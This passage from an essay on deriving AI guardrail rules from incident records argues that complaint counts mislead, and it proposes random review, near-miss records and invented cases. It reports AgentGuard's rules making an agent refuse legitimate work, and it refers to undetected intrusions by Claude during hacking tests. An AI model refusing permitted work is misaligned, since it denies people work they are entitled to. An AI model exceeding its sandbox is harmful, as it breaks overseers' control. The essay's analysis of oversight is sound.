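Counting complaints can even make the less risky action look more dangerous. If agents send 10,000 published reports a year, of which 0.2% do harm, and 100 customer lists, of which 10% do harm, the company receives 20 complaints about the reports and ten about the lists.

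AgentGuard's results fit this account. Its rules came entirely from an agent's failures, and they made the agent refuse legitimate work. Dai and Wang didn't test rules drawn from both failures and successes, so the one-sided record may not fully explain the refusals.

Feedback from a guardrail's users may be skewed in the opposite direction, as it was in the imagined sales department that reported every refusal as an error. Users see a refusal immediately, while a leak may go unnoticed for months, as the intrusions by Claude did. Someone who wanted to weaken a guardrail could also submit false complaints.

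### Correcting the record

The simplest remedy is to review some requests that nobody complained about. If the company in the example picked 200 requests of each kind at random, reviewers would expect to find about 20 harmful ones among the customer lists and two among the invoices. That is enough to show that a ban makes sense for customer lists but not for invoices. The sample would not settle whether to ban payroll requests, because the expected eight harmful ones are too close to the nine or ten that would justify a ban. The sample should include requests that the guardrail refused, and reviewers should judge each request without knowing what the guardrail decided.

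Random samples usually miss very rare events. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 of its test runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six affected ones. Companies therefore also need targeted searches and a record of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. They could have a second person review some of the alerts that staff dismissed. Such a reviewer might have disagreed with the decision of 27 June, though hindsight makes that seem more likely.

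Invented cases can fill other gaps. A reviewer can change one fact of an incident at a time, as Case Repositories proposed, but all the variants will then share the incident's setting. She would get a wider range by starting some invented cases from ordinary requests instead. Schauer suspects that imagined cases distort judgment less than real ones, partly because the decision affects no actual people, but he leaves this hypothesis for others to test.

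Like Sherwin, he advises judges to decide the first case narrowly and wait for several more before making a general rule. A reviewer using Horty's reason model could do this by recording a longer reason, such as "confidential, external and no signed agreement". She could shorten it after seeing more cases, though Schauer warns that the first case may still influence how she sees the later ones.

Waiting for reports is the wrong policy for harms that must not happen even once. If one harmful transfer were as bad as 10,000 needless refusals, the company in the example would be right to ban all five kinds of file, and it could work that out before receiving any reports. Similarly, a company about to test a model's hacking skills already knows that an open internet connection would be dangerous. It can require testers to confirm that the connection is closed before every run, including runs in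 a contractor's environment.
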